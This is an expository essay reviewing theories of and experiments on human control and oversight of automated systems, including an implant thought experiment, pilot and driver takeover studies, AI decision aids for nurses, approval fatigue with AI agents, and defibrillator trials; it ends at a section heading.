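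Neither condition requires anyone to approve the implant's pulse, and the reasons the implant must respond to need not be the wearer's. For automated cars, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that the system should follow the traffic rules set by public authority, and possibly not an individual driver's personal interpretation of them. The singer would rather risk a small seizure than fall silent during a concert, while an authority deciding whether the singer may drive might want every seizure caught. Two people could therefore accept the tracking condition and disagree about whether this implant meets it.

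A system can be under human control and still be bad. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count this as meaningful human control, since the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander is clearly to blame.

### Four versions of the implant

Changing a few details of the implant makes the accounts come apart.

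| Version | A person approves or can stop each act | Control in advance | Tracking and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The singer and neurologist choose the threshold and understand it | No control | Control | Control, if the detector is sound |
| They choose it in the same way, but the detector responds to jaw clenching and nobody knows | No control | Control, if a proper procedure is enough | No control |
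| The maker resets the threshold overnight, and one of its engineers understands the effects and accepts responsibility | No control | Control for the maker, none for the singer | Possibly control |
| The pulse waits for a distant technician, who presses a button whenever a light flashes | Control on paper | Depends on who chose when the light flashes | No control, if the technician is the only safeguard |

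The technician could keep up, since people can react to a light in about a fifth of a second. But a reflex is hardly a decision, and the technician knows nothing about the singer. Defenders of approval can reply that they meant approval by a person with enough information and time to think. That would take longer than the second available, so their revised account makes every sufficiently fast protective device uncontrolled by definition. One could accept that for weapons and demand slower ones, but a seizure can't be delayed to give someone time to decide.

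The overnight update is a problem for tracking and tracing. Someone understands the change and answers for it, so the implant may be under meaningful human control, yet the singer wakes up with an implant that behaves differently and had no say in the change. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and stresses that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. Here, the maker controls the threshold. The singer may still be achieving the broad goal of having few seizures, while having lost control over when they can speak. It is therefore more useful to ask who controls which part of the implant's behaviour than whether the implant is under human control.

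### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, think the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" obscure a difference in the causal role a person plays. A person's involvement is *constitutive* if the process can't produce a decision without it, and *corrective* if the decision comes out by default and the person can prevent, change or override it. They compare the constitutive role to a gate and the corrective role to a switch. On the standard ten-level scale of automation, a computer that waits for approval is just one level below one that allows a limited time for a veto, but Baum and Laux consider the person's role in the two cases different in kind.

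Their corrective category includes people on the loop, people who review the machine's behaviour later and adjust it, and people who set its limits beforehand. Automatic emergency braking acts too fast for a driver to correct, but a driver who can adjust its sensitivity beforehand still has corrective influence.

Baum and Laux add that control in advance requires people to be able to inspect how the system behaves and revise its limits during its working life. If a surgeon fixes the implant's threshold during the operation and nobody can change it afterwards, the singer's one-time decision counts as design rather than oversight.

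Oversight requires more than a gate or a switch. Baum and Laux say an overseer must be systematically prepared, and able to monitor the system and intervene in ways that substantially reduce risk, though they concede that "substantially" is hard to define. The technician who presses a button when a light flashes has a constitutive role, because no pulse happens without the button, but does not oversee the system.

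Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, classify set-ups by how many questions the machine sends to the person. They use a concept from the theory of computation, the *oracle machine*, which is a program that can pause, send a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. Here the outside source is a human, and a question counts as real only if different answers can lead to different sets of outcomes.

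If the program asks no real questions, the person can only let it run or halt it, which Chiodo and colleagues call *trivial monitoring*. In an *endpoint action*, the program asks one real question and the answer is the final output. In an *involved interaction*, it asks more than one, with no fixed limit. A driver using a route planner might accept or reject a single route, choose from several, or work through the destination, timing and stops with the program. A fixed series of questions could in principle become one choice at the end, but twenty yes-or-no questions would become a menu of 1,048,576 options, so set-ups that are equivalent in theory can be very different for the person using them.

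Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because each question reveals something about what the machine is doing at that point, so one large black box becomes a chain of smaller ones. But responsibility becomes harder to assign, since the outcome now depends on many human and machine steps. They call this trade-off between explanation and responsibility unavoidable.

Suppose a neurologist and the programming software for a singer's implant choose its settings through a dozen rounds of questions and adjustments, and the implant then silences the singer during an emergency call. The records explain the settings in detail, but no single adjustment is obviously the cause. If the neurologist had picked one of three factory settings, there would be much less to explain and much less doubt about who made the choice.

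The classification is mathematical, but the argument for the trade-off is verbal, and calling the trade-off "unavoidable" seems too strong. Chiodo and colleagues think that even a full record may not reveal how much each human answer mattered. For a simple device, however, an engineer could replay the brain signal with one setting changed and see whether the pulse still occurs. The remedy Chiodo and colleagues propose is also limited for fast devices, because nobody can answer even one thoughtful question in the second before the pulse. Any involved interaction has to happen in the clinic.

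### The person who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can end up protecting the technology by absorbing the blame for a failure, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a *Los Angeles Times* headline attributed the accident primarily to human error. Operators had shut off pumps supplying cooling water, but no instrument in the control room directly showed the water level they needed to know, and the instrument they relied on gave a misleading reading.

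Certification can build in blame for the human when a handover fails. US rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the autopilot handles. According to Elish, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be at fault. In a starker case described by Chiodo and colleagues, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 after giving the person at the wheel 0.2 seconds' warning. That person had been looking down, allegedly at a phone, but also had almost no time to react, and they were held legally liable while the company was not.

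Operators don't always take the blame. When the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the manufacturer was blamed, not the technicians. Elish points out that the facts emerged slowly, and that the technicians could have learned of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain. She studied a handful of prominent cases and their press coverage, so her work shows how misplaced blame can arise, but not how often. She also accepts that automation has made flying much safer. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, in *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence*, raise the same worry about misplaced blame in medicine.

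In a moral crumple zone, the person named in the report lacked the understanding or power that would make blaming them fair. This can look like tracing because the report names someone.

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that rules can encourage this. He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen stress human discretion and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement, though none of the seven defines it precisely. Green objects that most research finds people unable to do the checking these policies expect, and that the promise of checking makes faulty algorithms look acceptable. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial-recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States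 did overrule algorithms, but frequently to detain defendants the algorithm had recommended for release.

Green acknowledges that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. He still thinks most of the research shows that people check algorithms badly, and the experiments on human supervisors bear on whether he is right. His cases differ from the implant because a judge has far more than a second to think. If judges still check algorithms badly, a longer veto window won't be enough to make someone a good overseer.

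Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025) that regulators and hospitals leave much of the job of making medical AI safe to individual clinicians, who are poorly prepared for it. He told Michigan Law in an interview that clinicians often aren't good at catching AI errors. They lack time, many have had no training in how the systems fail, and they are prone to automation bias.

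Often no suitable clinician is available. An AI system that examines eyes could help most in places without an eye specialist, but it can't help them if a specialist has to confirm every result. Price's objection here would hold even if specialists checked results perfectly.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare vague assurances about a "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies make products sound kinder to the environment than they are. They trace the loop to remote-controlled machines, where information flows from sensors to a controller and instructions flow back. Systems that decide about loans or benefits usually have no such return path, so "in the loop" tells the public very little about what the person does. This part of their criticism does not apply to an automatic insulin pump, which does form a loop with the body because sugar readings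 change the insulin dose, which then changes the next readings. Their practical test for both kinds of system is what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence there is for it. If the person has no evident effect, they suspect humanwashing.

### Replies to the critics

One reply to the critics is that most of the failures they found come from badly designed jobs. Chiodo and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight: the overseer understands the system, can act on their own judgement, has the power to intervene and shares the aims of the oversight. The person in the Uber car had only 0.2 seconds' warning, and so had no real power to intervene. Baum and Laux propose dividing the work, so that one person watches individual decisions, another looks for patterns across many decisions and a third checks that everyone is following the rules. Someone who reviews a month of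 the implant's pulses could notice that they cluster at mealtimes, which nobody could see from a single pulse.

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, proposes a task that is easier for people than constant checking. Users should intervene only occasionally, for a limited time, and without shutting the system down for good. The driver of a self-parking car might pause it while small children walk past, steer it by hand for a moment, or make it turn earlier than usual to avoid the soil around a tree. The automatic system then resumes by itself, so nobody has to remember to switch it back on. The singer could similarly suspend the implant for a two-hour concert and have it restart on its own. That is more control than the technician's button gives anyone, although the singer still doesn't decide on individual pulses.

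Whether a checker helps may also depend on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. Medical Economics reports on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that pairing people with AI improved results where people alone had been better than the AI, but adding a person made results worse where the AI alone had been better. This undermines any general rule that a human check is always safer or that it is useless.

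The critics still want people to hold these systems to account. Green wants a government agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, Price wants hospitals to give clinicians clear and limited roles in the short term. In the long term, he wants regulators to test medical AI with minimal help from clinicians, and experts to audit random samples of its work. He cites a pneumonia detector that did well in the hospital where it was developed but failed elsewhere because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings. An audit across hospitals could find this problem, which a doctor looking at one X-ray could easily miss.

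These proposals require work that many institutions can't yet afford. Price himself notes that small and underfunded hospitals lack the staff to test AI locally and rely on their clinicians instead. Removing the clinician before someone else takes over the checking would leave their patients with less protection, even if the clinician checked poorly.

The criticism most weakens the idea that control means approving each act, because that idea relies entirely on the person at the final moment. Control in advance can be just as meaningless if the neurologist hurries through the settings and the singer signs a form without understanding it. The clinic then has a record of a standing decision that nobody really made.

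### Signs of control

Some signs of control are observable whichever account is right:

- Who set the limits? Records should identify who chose the threshold, what alternatives they had, and whether the person living with the device took part.
- Who can foresee what the device will do? Researchers can ask wearers and clinicians to predict its response in particular situations, then compare the predictions with its log. Nobody would have predicted the pulse at the first bite of an apple.
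- Who can suspend it, and how quickly? A switch at the clinic is not much use to someone at home at night, or to a dying patient who no longer wants shocks from a defibrillator.
- Who can change the limits later? The wearer has less control if the maker can also change them without saying so.
- Who reviews what the device did? It matters whether the reviewer can get a setting changed, because storing the log is not a review.

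## Experiments on people who supervise automation

A switch that suspends a device helps only if someone notices that the device is failing. Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested whether people notice such failures. In these experiments, a person works at a simulator while a machine does part of the task. The experimenters make the machine fail and record whether the person notices and how long it takes.

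The early results conflicted. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) describes a 1977 experiment in which Ephrath and Curry had 15 professional pilots land a simulated aircraft in zero visibility, with the autopilot flying all, part or none of the approach. The pilots missed failures only on an axis they were flying by hand. Kessel and Wickens, at the University of Illinois, found the opposite in several years of experiments with a simpler task, following a moving target on a screen. People who steered noticed a fault in the controls sooner than people who watched a machine steer. Gawron favours Rouse's explanation that steering by hand helps if it gives the person a feel for the fault and leaves some attention to spare, and that landing in gusty wind leaves very little.

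### Reliable machines and divided attention

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people work at a computer flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while the computer monitored the gauges and corrected most malfunctions. They were therefore on the loop for the gauges and had to catch whatever the computer missed.

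*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a technical report from the same laboratory, gives the details for a group of 24 participants. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. When the computer missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot a pointer that had drifted off centre. For some participants the computer caught the same number in every block, either 14 or 9, and for others it alternated between the two. All the participants knew that the computer could miss malfunctions.

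In the 1992 report, one group supervised a computer that caught malfunctions at a constant rate, while the other supervised a computer whose rate kept changing. After about 20 minutes, the constant-rate group was catching far fewer of the malfunctions its computer missed than the variable-rate group, which soon caught more than 80%. Within the constant-rate group, it made no significant difference whether the computer caught 14 malfunctions or only 9, so people stopped checking the less reliable computer about as readily as the more reliable one. When the researchers switched off the computer's monitoring near the end, the constant-rate group improved but still caught fewer malfunctions than the variable-rate group.

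People in the 1993 study monitored the gauges very well when that was their only task, however reliable the computer was. When they also had two other jobs to do by hand, they took attention away from the job that the computer was mostly doing for them. Complacency here looks more like a decision about where to direct attention than like laziness. In a related study that Gawron summarises, people caught 70% of engine malfunctions when they did the monitoring themselves and under 40% when they were backing up a computer. Pilots caught fewer than 60%.

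Even in the more reliable version of the 1992 task, the computer missed a malfunction twelve times an hour. Few people see failures that often at work. If a real system failed once in 1,000 hours, a researcher who had 40 people each watch it for two hours would have to repeat the experiment about a dozen times to see one failure. So researchers make failures more frequent, and participants learn to expect them. This probably makes people in a laboratory more watchful than people at work, so the experiments may understate complacency. On the other hand, a student earning course credit has less reason to care than a pilot with passengers, which may bias the results in the opposite direction.

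### Following wrong advice

In *Automation*, a report to NASA on research done with Kathleen Mosier, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error that people make when they rely too much on a machine. In *omission errors*, they miss a problem because the machine did not point it out. In *commission errors*, they follow a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

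In the first experiment, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft through 100 events that needed a response, such as a gauge moving into the red. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six more. These students knew that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always accurate.

On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six silent events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct readings were on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them.

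The students with the aid still handled more of the 100 events correctly, 88.7 compared with 83.7 for those without it. They handled about 11 more correctly among the 88 events where the aid was right, and about 6 fewer among the 12 where it was wrong. The overall advantage disappears if a mistake that the aid causes does 1.8 times as much harm as one that it prevents.

In the next experiment, Skitka tested whether a second person would reduce errors. The study compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, in which a co-pilot helped to monitor the instruments while also doing multiplication problems. The pairs did no better, perhaps because both members were looking at the same aid. Across all conditions, participants missed 1.85 of six silent events on average and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Neither showing the word "Verify" beside every instruction nor telling participants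 that they must verify made a difference. Explaining the two kinds of error helped a little. Those who heard the explanation followed 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but missed just as many silent events.

Practice with an automated aid that sometimes fails may do more than warnings to make people check it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes earlier experiments in which an aid diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When the diagnosis was wrong, 21% of participants followed it in one experiment and 75% in another. Most of them had skipped some of the readings that would have exposed the mistake. People who had never seen the aid fail, for instance in training, were more likely to skip these checks.

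In experiments by Manzey and colleagues, some people saw the readings that contradicted the automation and discounted them, while others looked at the readings without taking them in. A log of which screens an operator opened is therefore weak evidence that the operator checked anything.

Manzey and colleagues also describe an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues that compared two automated aids. Both diagnosed a fault and recommended a repair, but one then carried out the repair unless the operator vetoed it in time. People with the veto spent more time checking the diagnosis, and they coped better when the aid later broke down completely. This is weak evidence against the worry of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control that a short time to veto makes people go along with the machine. The two groups worked under different time pressure and both improved a lot with practice, so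 Manzey and colleagues don't think the result has a clear interpretation.

### Taking back control

A person who notices a failure must then work out what state the system is in and take over. Researchers began studying this step in the 1970s. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, and then made it fail. People with poor *situation awareness*, the grasp of what is going on and what will happen next, took longer to decide after the failure. Keeping people more involved in the decisions reduced the loss of situation awareness.

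Researchers call this the *out-of-the-loop performance problem*. The name is confusing because the people affected are usually on the loop or even in it. They have the authority to intervene but have lost track of what is happening. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) tested different divisions of work between person and machine with 30 people. Letting the machine carry out the actions helped most while everything worked, but it left people worse at recovering when the machine failed.

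Recovery times vary widely. The table gives the range of response times that Gawron reports for two simulator experiments with private and professional pilots. The first had 29 pilots and the second 24.

| Failure | Experiment | Fastest to slowest response |
|---|---|---|
| Nose drifts slowly up or down | First | 21 to 85 seconds |
| Aircraft rolls at a moderate rate | First | 12 to 54 seconds |
| Attitude indicator drifts slowly | Second | 13 to 263 seconds |
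| Nose pitches down | Second | 4 to 16 seconds |
| Aircraft rolls fast | Second | 1 to 5 seconds |

The pilots responded fastest to the most obvious failures. In an older experiment in the same review, an autopilot either quietly stopped working or slowly steered the aircraft off course. Pilots missed 39 of 216 quiet failures but only 5 of 216 steering failures, which supports Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously.

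When a pilot has a fixed time to respond, the slowest responses in the table matter more to the system's designer than the average. If a drifting attitude indicator left one minute before recovery became impossible, some of these pilots would have responded with 45 seconds to spare, and at least one would have been more than three minutes late.

Drivers of automated cars face the same problem with far less training. Zhang (2019) divides a driver's take-over into steps that resemble the critical path of the insulin alarm. The driver must perceive the signal, understand it, choose a response, return hands and feet to the controls, and then steer or brake. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, timed 26 drivers in a simulator at motorway speed. The median driver took about 4.6 seconds to resume control with no other task and about 6.1 seconds when busy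 with one. Individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, so a ten-second warning would be enough for the median driver but not for the slowest.

The drivers in that experiment faced no emergency, and people generally take over faster when the situation looks urgent. Even so, the 0.2 seconds of warning before the Uber crash was about a tenth of what the fastest of these drivers needed. A driver who has put a hand on the wheel also may not yet understand what is happening on the road.

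The evidence is less clear on how attentive drivers are before the signal. Vasta and Biondi (2025) conducted a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because earlier findings were mixed. Some studies had found that partial automation gave drivers an unsuitable mental workload, while others had found about the same workload as in ordinary driving. Some had also found a marked increase in glances away from the road.

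### The lumberjack effect and its critics

If involvement helps people recover, more automation should make failures worse. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, because taller trees fall harder. Their best evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis, led by Onnasch, of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system had a higher degree if it automated later stages of the work, such as deciding as well as analysing, or did more within a stage.

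The analysis used a rank correlation, which runs from −1, if performance fell with every step up in automation, to 1, if it rose with every step. The average correlation was 0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 after it broke down and people had to do the task by hand. Situation awareness tended to fall as automation increased, and so did workload, though less consistently.

The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments in which the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action, with correlations of 0.68 and −0.90. However, the −0.90 seems to rest on only two of the six experiments, both from one Berlin laboratory. The method also ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly, so it shows the direction of an effect but very little about its size. Both limits weaken the results as a reason for designers to let a machine diagnose and leave the choice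 to a person.

Jamieson and Skraaning object that these experiments are weak evidence about skilled work. Only four of the 18 had participants who weren't students, and in one of those four, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. The four don't consistently support the lumberjack effect. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), by the same two researchers, reports an experiment in which licensed operating crews followed realistic procedures in a full nuclear control-room simulator, with different amounts of computer support. The crews handled failures no worse with more automation, and their situation awareness rose.

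Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. A valve in the simulated plant failed, but the computer support kept working, and a working aid might well help people deal with a broken valve. The awareness measure asked operators which readings were important, and someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The study had only eight crews in each condition and didn't measure routine performance. The operators also reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty with more automation.

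Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, revisited four control-room studies. In one, automation brought a plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers picked out 17 probable cases of operators losing track, had experts examine them, and concluded that the expected drops in performance had not occurred. In another, they tried to calculate how automated six realistic scenarios were, and found that they could justify almost any ranking by choosing what to count. If engineers can't tell which of two real situations is more automated, a law relating the degree of automation to failure won't help them much.

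One experiment did test professionals with an aid that gave wrong advice. As Manzey and colleagues describe it, Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the wings or tail, which call for different responses. Correct advice helped considerably, but wrong advice made the pilots do worse than with no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The harm was greater when the aid recommended an action as well as naming the problem. So expertise does not protect people from bad advice, whether or not it helps them take over a plant. Wickens and colleagues regard the effect in real workplaces as an open question.

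### Nurses with a misleading prediction

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes the largest recent experiment on this question. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. Participants performed well if they reported high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

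Every case came with a display of vital signs, laboratory results and personal details, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). The researchers varied the AI help that participants received: none, a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, notes marking the relevant data, or both the prediction and the notes.

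Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its prediction was most accurate. When the prediction was most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse, rating emergencies as safe and safe patients as emergencies, even in cases that nurses without AI had found easy. A drop of more than 100% presumably means that, on average, they were more worried about the safe patients than about the emergencies.

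The explanatory notes sometimes pointed to data that didn't support a bad prediction, but they made little difference once the prediction was on the screen. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said overwhelmed whatever effect the notes had. Notes without a prediction had similar but weaker effects, good and bad. In follow-up analyses, the participants could not reliably tell when the AI was right. Morey and colleagues therefore think the prediction changed how people thought about the patient, and they don't blame laziness or a conscious decision to leave the judgement to the machine.

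A crude calculation can use the middle of each range, a gain of 60% and a loss of 108%, and assume that every prediction is either at its best or at its worst. The AI would then help on average as long as fewer than about 36% of its predictions were misleading. Most products would easily meet that threshold. But the average would hide the patients whom a nurse would have recognised as emergencies without help. This is why Morey and colleagues want tests to report good, mediocre and bad predictions separately.

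Nearly all the participants were students, and they read records, so they couldn't see whether a patient looked ill. The researchers adjusted for clinical experience, but 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how experienced staff would perform. Evidence from a working hospital is more encouraging. In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) studied 9,938 patients at one academic centre. Patients whose care involved AI warnings were 10.4 percentage points less likely to need a rapid response team, move to intensive care or suffer a cardiac or respiratory arrest. The study was observational, so something other than the warnings may explain part of the difference. Both results could be right, since a hospital can improve outcomes for most patients and still lose some whom the AI wrongly rates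 as safe.

In their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding a person helps where people alone do better than the AI. They also found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The losses came mainly in decision tasks, and people gained more from AI when the task was to create something. A hospital would find it hard to apply the first finding, because in the Ohio State study neither the nurses nor the AI did better on every patient, and the nurses couldn't tell for which patients they should trust their own judgment.

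### Skills that people stop using

Short simulator experiments can't show how years of assistance affect a person's skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it afterwards.

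That study was also observational. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with AI, and the patients they examined without it may have changed in ways the researchers could not fully correct for. A drop of six percentage points within months would be alarming if lost skill caused all of it. But doctors may instead have become less attentive as they got used to a machine pointing things out, in which case their performance might recover faster.

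A small experiment suggests that the way a system helps people diagnose faults affects how well they perform. Gawron reports that Kerstholt and Passenier gave 30 maritime students one of two systems for diagnosing faults on a ship. With one, students entered readings and worked towards the diagnosis, while the other produced the diagnosis automatically. Both gave the same advice, but students with the automatic system took more wrong actions. After the researchers removed the systems, students who had entered readings also approached new problems more methodically.

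### Approving an AI agent's actions

AI agents, programs that carry out many steps of a task by themselves, give supervisors more to check than a gauge or a percentage. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) connect older research on automation to these systems. They argue that supervising agents erodes the abilities that supervision requires. Their position paper reviews existing studies and reports no new experiment.

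Many agents stop and ask the user for permission. Mitchell and colleagues describe *approval fatigue*, in which users approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention. To judge a request properly, the user would have to follow the agent's plan, its earlier actions and the tools it is using. The agent produces all of this faster than anyone can read, so people take shortcuts. In one study, experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

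The user of an agent also differs from the pilot or the control-room operator in wanting the task finished. The same person requests the task and checks that it is done safely, so each careful check delays what they asked for. Mitchell and colleagues add that companies may train later models on users' responses. If tired users approve bad actions, the next model could learn from those approvals. This is plausible, but they present it as a potential feedback loop, not a measured effect.

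They want developers to add deliberate pauses at important decisions and displays that help users regain their understanding of what the agent is doing. They also want employers to train overseers to recognise fatigue, rotate them, and give them work that maintains their skills. The older experiments support some of these ideas more than others. Skitka's students ignored a verification prompt that appeared with every instruction, so users will probably click through a pause that appears with every action. People who had seen a machine fail checked it more carefully, which supports letting overseers practise on an agent that makes mistakes before they supervise one that seldom does.

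## Trials and records of defibrillators that shock with and without human consent

Defibrillators provide some evidence on whether patients live longer when a machine can act without human approval. Experiments in simulators can show how well people supervise a machine, but they can't measure patient survival. Some defibrillators shock only when a rescuer presses a button, some shock unless the patient objects, and some shock without anyone's approval.

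A defibrillator sends an electric current through the heart to stop a dangerous rhythm in the ventricles, the chambers that pump blood to the lungs and the rest of the body. In *ventricular fibrillation*, the ventricles quiver and pump almost nothing, so the person collapses within seconds. In *ventricular tachycardia*, they beat in an organised way but too fast. Some people with this rhythm lose consciousness, while others stay awake, and it sometimes stops by itself. Some cardiac arrests don't respond to a shock, either because the heart has no electrical activity or because its electrical signals no longer make the muscle pump. Those patients need chest compressions and treatment of the cause.

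A patient in fibrillation needs a shock within a few minutes. *The Automatic External Cardioverter-Defibrillator* (Martínez-Rubio and Barón-Esquivias, 2004) reports that survival falls by roughly 7% to 10% for each minute without one. Fibrillation also tends to fade into a complete absence of electrical activity, which a shock can't reverse. *Automated external cardioversion defibrillation monitoring in cardiac arrest* (Ali, Bloom and colleagues, 2008) cites hospital figures showing that 38% of patients survived to go home if the shock came within three minutes, compared with 21% if it came later.

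### The button on a public defibrillator

Defibrillators in airports and railway stations give the rescuer spoken instructions. The rescuer sticks two pads to the patient's chest, and the machine analyses the heart rhythm. If a *semi-automatic* model finds a rhythm that a shock can treat, it prompts the rescuer to press a button, so the rescuer is in the loop. A *fully automatic* model delivers the shock without a button press.

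Beckers, Fries and colleagues (2005), in *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, compared how untrained people used the two types. In Aachen, 236 first-year medical students tried to rescue a manikin without coaching, half with each type. A week later, after a 15-minute lecture on defibrillation in general, they tried again.

| | Semi-automatic | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|
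| Average time to shock, first attempt | 77.5 s | 85.2 s |
| Average time to shock, after the lecture | 55.0 s | 59.6 s |
| Gave a shock safely, first attempt | 92.4% | 95.8% |
| Gave a shock safely, after the lecture | 95.8% | 97.5% |
| Failed to give a shock, after the lecture | 0 of 118 | 3 of 118 |

The students were faster with the semi-automatic model, which has a shock button, than with the automatic one. The automatic model shocked 21 seconds after it began its analysis, while the semi-automatic one was ready to shock after 18, which explains only part of the difference. The three students who failed had misunderstood the automatic model's voice prompts. They looked for a shock button and switched the device off instead. Beckers and colleagues conclude that after the lecture everyone could deliver a shock within a minute, but this doesn't fit with those three failures or with the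 range of 35 to 95 seconds they report.

Removing the button could not have saved much time. The machine's part took 18 of the 77 seconds, and most of the rest went on opening the device, baring the chest and placing the pads, which the rescuer must also do with the automatic model. A rescuer already beside the patient can press a button in about a second. Beckers and colleagues think the automatic model has a different benefit, because it spares a frightened stranger the decision to shock. Trials on manikins test this poorly, since rescuers have no fear of hurting a manikin.

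### When the machine's analysis is the delay

Hospitals bought automated external defibrillators (AEDs), the kind found in public places, so that ward nurses who rarely see a cardiac arrest could give a shock without learning to read heart rhythms. *Automated external defibrillators and survival after in-hospital cardiac arrest* (Chan, Krumholz and colleagues, 2010) examined 11,695 arrests at 204 US hospitals between 2000 and 2008. Staff used an AED in 4,515 of them.

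| Rhythm | Share of arrests | Survival with an AED | Survival without | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shock can treat it | 17.8% | 38.4% | 39.8% | 1.00 (0.88 to 1.13) |
| A shock can't treat it | 82.2% | 10.4% | 15.4% | 0.74 (0.65 to 0.83) |
| All arrests | 100% | 16.3% | 19.3% | 0.85 (0.78 to 0.92) |

The ratio is adjusted for differences between patients and between hospitals, and a value below 1 means lower survival with an AED. Survival was reduced only among patients the devices couldn't shock, with no difference among those they could.

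Rescuers have to stop chest compressions while an AED analyses the rhythm, which took ten seconds in the training model the Aachen students used. *Hospital heart attack findings a shock* (MJA InSight+, 2010) reports that Chan and colleagues suggested such pauses lengthen the interruptions in the first few minutes, when compressions matter most. If no shock can treat the patient's rhythm, the analysis delays the only useful treatment. A clinician with a manual defibrillator can check the rhythm on the screen and carry on with compressions.

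Pauses of that length seem unlikely to explain all of a one-quarter drop in survivors. Nobody assigned the devices at random, so sicker patients or less experienced staff may account for some of the difference. The American Heart Association objected in 2013 that hospitals had probably put AEDs where the cardiac arrest team was slower to arrive. But Chan and colleagues had found the same pattern in monitored and unmonitored units, and when they matched patients by the unit where the arrest happened.

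Stewart (2017), in *Automated external defibrillators in the hospital*, recounts how the association endorsed AEDs for hospitals in 2000, although its own task force acknowledged that no direct evidence supported their use there. The evidence came from public places, where the alternative to an AED is usually a long wait for an ambulance, whereas a hospital ward has a manual defibrillator down the corridor. One hospital reported that survival among patients who received shocks rose from 4 of 176 to 10 of 64 after it introduced AEDs, but it had trained its staff intensively at the same time. Stewart thinks a randomised trial is now practically impossible because so few American hospitals lack AEDs.

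Some cardiologists wanted to keep AEDs for particular situations. Cardiovascular Business reported on an editorial by David Haines, who wanted staff to start compressions first and switch the device to manual mode when the advanced team arrived. Peter Thompson, a cardiologist in Perth, told MJA InSight+ that remote wards and outpatient areas might still need AEDs. Stewart questioned the assumption behind the purchases, that ordinary nurses can't learn to recognise fibrillation without continual retraining.

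### A shock with nobody at the bedside

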